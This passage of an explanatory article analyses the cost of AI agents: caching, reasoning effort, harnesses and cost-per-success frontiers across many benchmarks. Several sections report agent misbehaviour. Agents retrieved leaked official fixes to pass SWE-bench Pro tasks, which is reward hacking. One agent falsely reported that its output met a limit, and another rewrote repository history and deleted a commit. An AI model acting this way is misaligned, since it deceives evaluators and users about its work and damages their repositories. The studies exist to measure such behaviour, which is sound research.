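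One reason the shorter skills didn't lower the bill seems to be that the agents used more tokens elsewhere. The selection was 2,470 tokens shorter than the original, and the model normally processes its instructions again in later calls, so the total saving per task should have been larger than that. It was only 1,457 tokens. Xu and Wu cite earlier research in which agents explored more after a rewrite removed useful details.

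Second, the removed text was already cheap, because 95% of input came from the cache. The other 5% is about 2,400 tokens per run, roughly half the length of an original skill, so much of the skill must have come from the cache even the first time the model read it in a run. An earlier run had probably left it there. A user who starts with an empty cache would pay full price for that first reading, so removing 2,470 tokens would save up to $0.002. That is substantial for a task that costs less than a cent, but only if the pass rate does not fall.

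Small savings are also hard to measure. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) tested software that compresses text on its way from the agent to the provider. The cost of the same task varied twofold between runs, and conclusions from a single run repeatedly turned out to be wrong. In one case, one run loaded 40 tools and another loaded 90, which changed the size of the first call by 40,000 tokens. That difference could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the compression.

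### How a cache rule can reverse a ranking

Removing text from the context can lower or raise the cost in dollars, depending on the cache rule. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep the model's earlier reasoning in the context and agents that drop it. It measures computing operations rather than dollars, counting those needed to process each token and to take each earlier token into account.

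In one of their examples, the context contains a task of 16,000 tokens, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a command of 100 tokens. The next call adds 500 tokens of input and generates 100 tokens. The number of tokens that the model has to process in that call depends on what the server has saved:

| What the server reuses | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and generated text | 600 | 700 |
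| Prompts only | 2,700 | 700 |
| Nothing | 18,700 | 16,700 |

If the server reuses generated text, keeping the reasoning is slightly cheaper than dropping it, because dropping it changes what comes before the command and the model has to process the command again. If the server reuses only prompts, keeping the reasoning is much more expensive, because the model has to process it again as new input.

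In recorded runs, the model Qwen3-8B continued from 103 shared starting points in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, once with its earlier reasoning and once without it. Dropping the earlier reasoning was 1.74 times as expensive as keeping it with reuse of generated text, about equally expensive with reuse of prompts only, and 0.34 times as expensive with no reuse. The ranking reversed even though the recorded responses, and therefore the success rates, were identical under all three reuse rules.

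The agents wrote more after losing their earlier reasoning. When rereading the context is cheap, this extra writing makes dropping the reasoning more expensive than keeping it. But dropping it saves money if the server has to process the whole context again in every call, because the shorter context saves more than the extra writing costs.

The timing of deletions also affects cost. In another set of 132 recordings, keeping only the latest five blocks of reasoning would have made the prompts 1.6% shorter but cost about four times as much as keeping everything, because the server would have had to reprocess the text that followed each deletion.

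Changes in the success rate can affect the cost per success more than any of these savings. With gpt-oss-20b, dropping the earlier reasoning raised the cost by 20%, but the agent solved 20 of 88 ScienceWorld tasks instead of 3, so the cost per success fell by about 82%. Three successes are too few for a precise figure. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, four models became 8% to 30% cheaper without their earlier reasoning, although the data were also consistent with no saving. Their accuracy fell by 9 to 23 percentage points. For a model that had been right 60% of the time, a 13-point loss would cancel a 22% saving.

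### Changing the harness but not the model

A new harness can change the prompt, the number of calls and the use of the cache at once. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 22 office tasks, such as answering questions about contracts, in two harnesses made by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. With the newer harness, the average cost per task fell by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12. The average completion score, which language models assigned, rose from 0.78 to 0.81, too small a difference to mean much with 22 tasks. If we treat the score as a pass rate, cost per success fell by 45%, from $0.27 to $0.15.

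| Model | Cost per task, old harness | Cost per task, new harness | Average score, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.24 | $0.15 | 0.79, 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 | $0.19 | $0.13 | 0.77, 0.82 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | $0.18 | $0.07 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.6 | $0.16 | $0.09 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| GLM 5.1 | $0.21 | $0.11 | 0.75, 0.78 |
| Palmyra X6 | $0.25 | $0.12 | 0.79, 0.87 |

Qwen 3.6 cost the least in the old harness, and Gemini Flash 3.5 cost the least in the new one. Ali and colleagues conclude that the harness affected cost more than the choice of model did on these tasks, since switching from the most to the least expensive model in the old harness would have saved only 36%. But their six models had similar costs, whereas one of Xu and Wu's two models cost about six and a half times as much as the other.

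The new harness puts unchanging text first so that the provider can cache it, summarizes old history, moves long tool results into files and stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed call. The experiment introduced these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one saved. The cost formula applies the ordinary price to all input, so it probably leaves out any savings from caching.

The absolute figures are inconsistent. The old harness reportedly used 14,200 tokens per task at a cost of $0.21, or about $14.80 per million tokens. That is close to Sonnet 4.5's price for output, although Ali and colleagues say that input accounts for nearly all of an agent's bill. The old harness also sent 49 kilobytes of instructions, roughly 12,000 tokens, on every turn, so 14,200 tokens would cover little more than one call. The token counts are probably incomplete, and the reported 38% reduction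 in tokens is reliable only if the same share is missing for both harnesses.

Ali and colleagues also ran the old harness only once, so they couldn't measure how much its results vary between runs. They work for Writer, which makes the new harness and Palmyra X6. The most expensive task, a multi-step research summary, got a lower score with the new harness, which isn't visible in the average. Its cost fell from $0.61 to $0.33, but its score fell from 0.80 to 0.60. If the score is treated as a success rate, cost per success still fell by 28%, even though fewer summaries succeeded.

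*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), a November study of 100 tasks, found that harnesses differed greatly in cost but little in accuracy. A minimal harness that gave the model only a command line was about as accurate as the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex, and more accurate with some models.

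## Does paying for more reasoning lower the cost of a solved task?

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting for requesting more or less computation before and between actions. The levels usually run from "low" to "xhigh" or "max", and some models also offer "none". In most measurements with agents, raising the effort made each solved task more expensive. The clearest exceptions occur when the agent fails most of its runs at the lower setting.

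### The break-even condition

If a higher reasoning setting multiplies the average cost of a run by c and the pass rate by s, it multiplies the cost per success by c/s. The cost per success falls only if the pass rate rises by a larger proportion than the cost per run (s > c).

Suppose a higher reasoning setting doubles the cost of a run from $1 to $2 and adds 30 percentage points to the pass rate. If the pass rate rises from 20% to 50%, the cost per success falls from $5 to $4. If it rises from 50% to 80%, the cost per success rises from $2 to $2.50.

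The possible gain in pass rate is limited, as it is with voting over repeated answers. An agent that already passes half its runs can at most double its pass rate, so a setting that more than doubles the cost per run will raise the cost per success.

*Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of agents' spatial abilities, is a typical case. Going from low to max effort raised Claude Opus 5's pass rate on 180 tasks from 35.0% to 50.6%, a factor of 1.45. The cost per task rose faster, from $10.47 to $19.21, a factor of 1.83, so the cost per success rose from about $30 to $38.

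Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found larger increases on 25 software tasks. With Opus 5, a solved task cost $0.75 at low effort, $1.89 at high and $3.62 at xhigh. With Claude Sonnet 5, it cost $1.76, $2.32 and $3.00 at the same levels. Opus 5 was cheaper than Sonnet 5 at low and high effort but more expensive at xhigh.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reports that more reasoning lowered the cost of a successful task. Claude Opus 4.7 built the same web application 18 times at high reasoning effort and 18 times at xhigh. Five of the high-effort applications worked without correction, compared with 16 at xhigh, and the median cost rose by only 9% to 29%. The cost per application that worked without correction therefore fell by roughly 60%.

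That result depends on what counts as a success. Nearly all the applications worked after a few corrective prompts, so the higher setting would just have cost more under a looser standard. The result may also depend on the prompt. When Mehta added a short instruction about visual design, only one run in six was flawless at either level.

### Eight models at several levels of effort

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning effort as a credence good, economists' term for something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it. If a run at xhigh effort succeeds, the user still doesn't know whether low effort would have been enough.

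The experiment compared different levels of reasoning effort on the same tasks, using eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models answered 30 competition problems from AIME 2026 ten times each and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond four times each. As agents, they attempted 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each only once per effort level.

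Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

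Some of these losses have a plausible cause. In one task, the agent had to clean up a code repository. At max effort, GLM-5.2 also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the benchmark's check required. Its run at lower effort passed.

However, most of the losses could be luck. If twenty tasks each had a 50% chance of success at both levels, there would be about five losses and five gains on average. Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, but Sun and colleagues describe the rate of such reversals as comparable to chance. So there is little evidence that more effort makes particular tasks harder.

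The next table uses the DeepSWE results to test the break-even condition. An agent attempts each task and makes one fresh attempt if the first fails. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per success, calculated from the reported averages.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $1.04 | 57.1%, $0.54 | 70.6%, $0.60 |
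| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $1.75 | 64.6%, $2.62 | 72.0%, $3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $2.83 | 76.8%, $4.94 | 79.9%, $7.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $8.69 | 59.0%, $18.63 | 64.2%, $27.43 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $9.07 | 57.5%, $9.56 | 61.5%, $9.98 |

For Luna, raising the reasoning effort from low to xhigh on both attempts multiplied the cost per task by about 15 and the successes by 25, so a solved task became cheaper. For Sol, the same change multiplied the cost per task by 3.6 and the successes by 1.3, so a solved task became more expensive. Low effort had the lowest cost per success for every model except Luna, which almost never succeeded with it.

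Based on the table, it also seems better to choose the model and effort level together. With two attempts each, Luna at xhigh effort solved more tasks than Sol at low effort, and its cost per success was about a fifth of Sol's.

A medium level of reasoning effort may also use the fewest tokens per solved task. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, so the agents had to work out what the tools did by trial and error. A solved task took 13,274 tokens at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

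Finding the best reasoning effort level can take many runs. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analysed particle-physics data in three sessions at each of four effort levels. At low effort, no session scored above 11% of an expert's result. The average score was 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max, but the three medium sessions ranged from 8% to 89%. Max effort cost twice as much as medium, $69 compared with $34, and three sessions per level are too few to tell whether it improved the score.

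### Easy tasks and runs without reasoning

On tasks that an agent solves at every level, extra effort can't raise the pass rate, so all of the extra spending is wasted. Sun and colleagues measured how much this waste costs. (Like any comparison restricted to shared successes, it leaves out the tasks where effort could have helped.)

On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Longer reasoning caused only part of this increase. Model calls per run also rose, from 14.7 to 28.4, and input costs rose from $0.17 to $0.60, which accounts for 44% of the increase. On Terminal-Bench, the cost of such tasks rose 2.5-fold for Sol and 3.0-fold for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold.

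In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 got full marks on a software task at all five effort levels, and the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The paper warns that a task with no room for improvement can show differences in cost but not in ability. Such results are sometimes misread as proof that effort doesn't matter. The researchers had picked this task because the agent seemed to be missing two of the 31 points, but faults in their checker had caused the loss.

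A harness can also use more reasoning than its tasks need. DeepSeek Harness turned on heavy reasoning for every request by default. When Weinberger and Hozez used a program to control Sonnet 5's effort on five tasks, the average cost per run fell from $0.28 to $0.07, and all 15 runs still passed. The same program saved only about 19% in the Claude Code harness.

Turning reasoning off can raise the cost of a solved task. On a set of agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. The run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as the low-effort run. Input costs rose twelvefold with four times as many calls, as one would expect when each call resends a growing history.

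### How much of the gain came from leaked answers?

SWE-bench Pro tasks are based on problems developers have already solved. In the original environment, the repository's history could contain the solution, and agents could also search for it online. Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had already found this behaviour in another model. Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort had retrieved the fix for 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When Jain, who works on the coding tool Cursor, removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

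Sun and colleagues applied the same restrictions to their 44 tasks. The table compares pass rates at each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels. The last row pools all eight models.

| Model | Fixes accessible, lowest and highest effort | Access restricted, lowest and highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4%, 77.3% | 59.1%, 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5%, 79.5% | 56.8%, 50.0% |
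| Kimi K3 | 65.9%, 93.2% | 54.5%, 70.5% |
| All eight models | 52.6%, 78.4% | 50.3%, 58.5% |

The restrictions hardly changed the pooled pass rate at low effort, but they removed about two thirds of the pooled gain from higher effort and all of the gain for Sol.

Leaked answers therefore make high effort look more cost-effective than it is. When the fixes were accessible, higher effort multiplied the pooled pass rate by 1.49, so the cost per run could have risen by up to 49% without raising the cost per success. With access restricted, the limit was 16%. The cost per run probably rose by much more than that, because on the tasks that each model still solved at every effort level, the highest effort cost at least 1.8 times as much as the lowest. Higher effort may not have raised Inkling's cost per success, because its pass rate more than doubled even with the restrictions.

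The leak also distorts the cost per success at a single reasoning level. If Sol's runs at xhigh had cost the same in both environments, the fall in its success rate from 77.3% to 59.1% would have raised its cost per success by 31%.

Copying an answer doesn't necessarily make a run cheaper. In one Open Library task, Sol at xhigh reasoning wrote its own fix, then found the official one in the history and copied it over its own work. The run cost $1.00. With reasoning off, Sol solved the same task for $0.19 without looking up the answer.

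These figures may understate what high effort can do, because the benchmark counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, and high-effort runs are more likely to reach that limit. Jain's results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, are also less extreme. Going from low to max effort raised Opus 4.8's score by 11.7 points with open access and by 7.7 points, about a third less, with the restrictions.

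### Starting low and retrying high

If low effort is enough for some tasks and not for others, a user could start low and raise the effort only when necessary. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version of this strategy, which they call naive laddering. The agent first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning level. If the result fails a check, the agent starts over at the highest level, and the user pays for both runs.

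Compared with always using the highest level, the ladder adds one low-effort run to every task and saves one high-effort run on each task that low effort solves. It is cheaper if

p × H > L

where L is the average cost of a low-effort run, p is its pass rate, and H is what a high-effort run would have cost on the tasks that low effort solves. If low-effort runs cost $0.25 and pass half the time, and high-effort runs cost $1, the ladder costs $0.75 per task instead of $1.

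The median saving across the eight models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on SWE-bench Pro with restricted access. The results on Terminal-Bench were mixed. For Sol, the ladder solved 88.6% of tasks instead of 83.0% and cost 17.4% less, so the cost per success fell by about 23%. For Kimi K3, the cost per success fell by about 40%. But the total cost rose for four of the models, by between 8% (Luna) and 88% (DeepSeek V4 Flash).

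Sun and colleagues emphasise that the ladder matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model and benchmark. On the agent benchmarks this was guaranteed, because they calculated the ladder's results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run solved it. The ladder also had two attempts at each task, compared with one for the highest level.

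The comparison in the DeepSWE table is fairer because every policy allows two attempts. For all five models, two attempts at the highest effort level solved more tasks than the ladder but cost more per success. The ladder is a compromise between the lower cost of low effort and the higher success rate of high effort.

All of these results assume a reliable check, because they use the benchmark's own tests to determine when to retry. A user whose check accepts a bad result misses a needed retry, and one whose check rejects a good result pays for an unnecessary, expensive run. The agent's own judgment of its work is a poor substitute for a reliable check. In a Terminal-Bench task about DNA, Sol, at its highest effort, reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's check showed that it didn't.

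Choosing the right reasoning level in advance would avoid paying for two runs. Sun and colleagues asked the models to read each task and pick the lowest level that would solve it, but this had no consistent advantage over choosing at random. *Ares* (2026) instead uses a small additional model to choose the effort for each step of a run, so that one difficult step doesn't make all the others expensive.

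The ladder looks better for some models if waiting time counts as a cost. Sun and colleagues valued a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and estimated how long each model takes to generate its output. Including this time raised the ladder's saving on Terminal-Bench from 17.4% to 26.3% for Sol and turned Luna's 8.2% loss into a 5.1% saving, but it reduced Kimi K3's saving from 30.5% to 19.6%. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, which makes waiting the larger part of the cost in most cases. The model's bill alone is a better guide for someone who leaves agents running overnight.

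### Two requests for the same effort

In Moon's experiment from July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 30 AIME problems five times with the effort explicitly set to "high" and five times with the setting left out. It got 139 of 150 answers right with the explicit setting and 137 without it, at a cost per correct answer of $0.0867 and $0.0766 respectively. These results could be read as evidence that high effort isn't worth the extra money.

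But according to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default, so both requests had the same effort setting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of effort. The difference in cost might come from an undocumented effect of specifying the setting explicitly, from chance, or from the order of the calls, since Moon's program always sent the explicit request first.

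A few expensive calls strongly influenced the result. The median call cost 4.2 cents with the explicit setting and 4.1 cents without it. On one problem, the explicit setting produced a correct answer for 39 cents, while all five calls without it gave wrong answers for less than a tenth of a cent each. That correct answer accounts for about a quarter of the total difference in spending. Moon gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents for the difference in cost per call, but none for the cost per correct answer.

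Moon also reports a small comparison in which the effort did differ. GPT-5.4-mini answered five problems once at each effort level and got four right at both. A correct answer cost 1.3 cents at low effort and 5.1 cents at high effort. Five problems are far too few to rule out a gain in accuracy.

### Long runs are not the same as high effort

In existing logs, runs that used more tokens usually didn't succeed more often, but that doesn't show what would happen if the user raised the reasoning effort.

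Suppose an agent spends $0.50 on each easy task and passes 90% of the time, and spends $2 on each hard task and passes 30% of the time. A higher reasoning setting makes every run 50% more expensive and raises the pass rates to 95% and 50%. The cost per success then falls from $6.67 to $6.00 on hard tasks but rises from $0.56 to $0.79 on easy ones. Someone who looked only at the agent's original logs might conclude that spending more on a task is useless, because the expensive runs, which are the ones on hard tasks, fail much more often than the cheap ones.

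Comparing runs of the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a task by cost and found that accuracy soon levelled off as cost rose. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy rose at first and then declined as output tokens increased.

Even this comparison doesn't measure the effect of effort, because all four runs used the same settings. One run of a task may cost more than another because the agent reasoned more carefully, or because it misread the problem and spent twenty extra steps recovering. The repeated views and edits in the expensive runs suggest that the second explanation is common. In such cases the extra money went to recovering from mistakes, which is different from paying for a higher effort setting. The ranking is good evidence that a long run doesn't indicate success, but it can't show whether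 xhigh would solve more tasks than low.

To find that out, someone has to change the setting and keep everything else the same. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) did this with four older models and found no gain in accuracy from higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. (Sun and colleagues cite this as a *reduction* in accuracy in most cases, but the 21 may include ties.)

In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the agents Codex and Claude Code build statistical models of how people play a word game. They ran every combination of agent, task, scoring measure, effort level and set of data once, for a total of 144 runs. Effort had its clearest effect on the resources the agents used, and more expensive runs by the same agent did not consistently produce better models. However, each agent, task and scoring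 measure had only 18 runs, or six at each of the three effort levels. A sample that small could easily miss a modest improvement in quality, while a large increase in cost would be easy to see.

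## How should success and cost be weighed when the better agent costs more?

The more expensive agent is worth using if its extra cost per additional completed task is less than what a completed task is worth to the user. Average cost per success doesn't measure that extra cost, because it spreads the extra spending over all completed tasks, including those the cheaper agent would have completed anyway.

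### What ten more tasks cost

In the earlier example, agent A completed 60 of 100 tasks for $110 and agent B completed 50 for $60. Their costs per success were $1.83 and $1.20. The incremental cost per extra success is

(cost of A − cost of B) / (successes of A − successes of B)

which is $50 / 10, or $5.00. This is far above either average, because a user who switches from B to A pays $50 more and gets only ten more tasks for it.

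An agent that does very little can have the lowest cost per success. Agent C, the earlier agent that refuses all but the ten easiest tasks, spends $2.90 in total, or $0.29 per success. Replacing C with B costs $57.10 more and completes 40 more tasks, which is $1.43 per additional task.

Ranking agents by cost per success makes sense if money is scarce and there are always more tasks to attempt. With $110 and an unlimited supply of similar tasks, A would complete 60, B would complete about 92, and C would attempt nearly 3,800 and complete about 379 of the easy ones. Someone with 100 particular bugs to fix can't do this, because C would fix only ten of them and spending the money saved on more runs of C wouldn't fix any others.

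### Choosing by value or by budget

Suppose a completed task is worth v dollars and a failed one is worth nothing. (A wrong result that nobody notices can be worse than nothing.) The net value of an agent is then v times the number of successes, minus the cost:

| Value of a completed task | Agent C | Agent B | Agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7.10 | −$10 | −$50 |
| $3 | $27.10 | $90 | $70 |
| $10 | $97.10 | $440 | $490 |

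B is a better choice than C when v is above $1.43, and A is a better choice than B when v is above $5.00. These thresholds are the incremental costs, so the user only needs to judge whether v is above or below $5.00. If the alternative is to pay a programmer $20 for each unfixed bug, A is clearly the better choice, despite its higher cost per success.

Under a budget cap, the rule is instead to choose the agent that completes the most tasks without exceeding the cap. With $80 for 100 tasks, the user can't afford to run A on all of them but can afford B, with $20 left over. The user could spend the $20 by giving a random 40% of the tasks to A and the rest to B. On average, this would complete 54 tasks and cost $80, although the actual bill could be higher.

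### The Pareto frontier and the convex hull

Of two more invented agents, D completes 45 tasks for $70 and E completes 55 for $100. There is no reason to choose D, because B completes more tasks for less money. C, B, E and A make up the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both tasks completed and cost.

E is still a poor choice. If the user assigns each task to A or B by coin toss, the two together complete 55 tasks for $85 on average, $15 less than E costs. On a plot of successes against cost, mixtures of two agents lie on the straight line between them, and E lies below the line between A and B. The convex hull is the outer edge formed by the best of these lines, so it includes C, B and A but not E.

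The incremental costs lead to the same conclusion. Going from B to E costs $8 per extra success, and going from E to A costs only $2. Anyone willing to pay $8 for an extra success should also be willing to pay $2 for one, and so should use A.

If using no agent counts as an option, with no cost and no successes, the hull starts at zero and runs first to the agent with the lowest cost per success. Here that is C, at $0.29 per success. Next come B, at $1.43 per extra success, and A, at $5.00 per extra success. The lowest cost per success therefore identifies the first agent on the hull, but which agent to choose depends on the value of a task.

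A user who can recognise failures can easily do better than assigning tasks at random. In the earlier breakdown of which tasks each agent solves, running B on everything costs $60, and running A on B's 50 failures costs another $46 and completes 30 of them. Together they complete 80 tasks for $106, which is more tasks than A completes alone, at a slightly lower cost. Each success beyond B's 50 now costs $1.53 instead of $5.00. This assumes that checking for failures is free and reliable, but it shows that the agents' separate totals aren't enough to decide how best to use them.

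### Simple retries against complex agents

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used this kind of comparison to argue that agent evaluations should control for cost. They tested agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. Three published agents used elaborate methods when their code failed those tests. LDB debugged the code, LATS explored alternative solutions, and Reflexion had the model write down what went wrong before trying again.

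The researchers compared these agents with much simpler strategies. "Warming" calls GPT-4 up to five times, gradually raising the temperature setting to make the output more random. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the code fails an example test. The table gives averages over five runs of the benchmark.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
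|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. LDB was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than warming, a difference well within the variation between runs. If the difference is real, LDB solved a sixth of a problem more than warming for an extra $3.91, or about $24 per extra problem solved. Going from escalation to warming cost 16 cents per extra problem.

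A single attempt with GPT-4 is on the Pareto frontier, since nothing cheaper in the table is as accurate. It isn't on the convex hull, because sending 56% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation would reach the same 89.6% accuracy for $1.49. The researchers also tested older versions of the models as a check, and there escalation was more accurate than a single GPT-4 attempt and cost less (87.6% for $0.42, compared with 86.5% for $2.94).

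Kapoor and colleagues argue that cost matters even to researchers who only want to find better designs. Retrying raises accuracy without any new idea, so a complex agent has to beat simple retries at a similar cost before researchers can credit its design for the improvement. The published papers had not made that comparison. The result doesn't show that debugging and reflection are useless, and Kapoor and colleagues say they may help on problems harder than those in HumanEval.

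They also tried to lower cost directly. They searched for prompts that used fewer worked examples but kept accuracy high on HotpotQA, where success meant retrieving all the right documents. With GPT-3.5, this cut the cost of running the agent by 53% with no loss of accuracy. With Llama-3-70B, it cut the cost by over 40%, but accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 62.2% for the best standard prompt. At those figures, each extra success from the standard prompt cost about 14 cents. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions.

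### Frontiers for nine benchmarks

Kapoor and Stroebl then led a much larger project, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Its October 2025 paper covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, it plots accuracy against cost and draws the convex hull, starting from zero because a user can always choose not to deploy an agent.

The most expensive entry was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort with four each. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also by far the cheapest of these, at $0.10 per million input tokens, so it may often have been on the frontier for the same reason as agent C. An agent on the frontier can still fail most tasks, as long as no alternative is both better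 and cheaper.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Whether the three extra points are worth the money depends on the value of a successful task. The extra cost is harder to justify on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in another cost $171, with accuracies two percentage points apart. Even if the more expensive agent was more accurate, the additional $1,406 yielded six more successes, at about $234 each.

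The frontier also depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars, because its tokens were expensive, at $15 per million for input and $75 per million for output. A price cut could put it on the dollar frontier for more benchmarks. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

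Choosing a harness often meant trading accuracy against cost. On two benchmarks, the researchers compared a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark, using 12 model configurations on each. The specialised harness was more accurate in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and the general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of 24. Neither type is better in general, so a user would need to know the incremental cost for the particular model and task.

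In the 21 comparisons mentioned earlier where higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy, the higher setting was probably off the frontier, since extra reasoning normally costs more. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so we can't conclude much from this result about the xhigh and max settings of 2026.

### Cost per task at ARC Prize

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, began requiring cost figures when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with one computing budget and 87.5% with a much larger one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives this variation in budget as the reason and calls cost a "solid starting point" for measuring efficiency.

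A year later, the leading results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, varied widely in cost. The first row comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, and the others come from ARC Prize's analysis of the same year. The last two columns treat the score as a pass rate.

| System, late 2025 | Score | Cost per task | Cost per success | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
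| Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 | $15 |
| Refinement system using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.00 | $55.56 | $170 |

All three are on the frontier, but the last step costs over ten times as much per extra success as the one before. The comparison is approximate because competition entries and commercial models solve different hidden puzzles. The scores are also out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the competition winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

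ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels, so readers can see how score and cost change as reasoning increases. Tasks that a model doesn't finish count as failures. According to the page's notes, the plot shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. This limit works like a budget cap and leaves out the expensive end of the frontier.

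By that rule, none of GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 would appear. The benchmark is a set of small games whose rules the agent has to discover. Its score also rewards using few actions, so it isn't a simple pass rate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports total costs for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations.

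| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, standard harness | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In these results the better agent usually costs less, so score and cost rarely conflict. All six Provider Adapter results, including two at effort levels not in the table, scored higher and cost less than all six standard ones. Within the standard harness, max effort had the highest score and the lowest cost. One likely reason is that an agent that works out the rules finishes quickly, while one that doesn't keeps making moves that add to the cost. Only two of the twelve results are on the cost-score frontier, and moving from max to high effort in the Provider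 Adapter adds $1,485 for a gain of 1.3 points.

However, a frontier can mislead if it combines results from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison of GPT-6 Astra (99.9%) with GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) used scores from two different tests.

The cost frontier also changes quickly. GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was therefore no longer a sensible choice, however much a completed task was worth, at least for work like the index's. Most of the models on the new cost frontier were OpenAI's, with some from Anthropic and Meta.

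### Choosing an agent's parts by cost-of-pass

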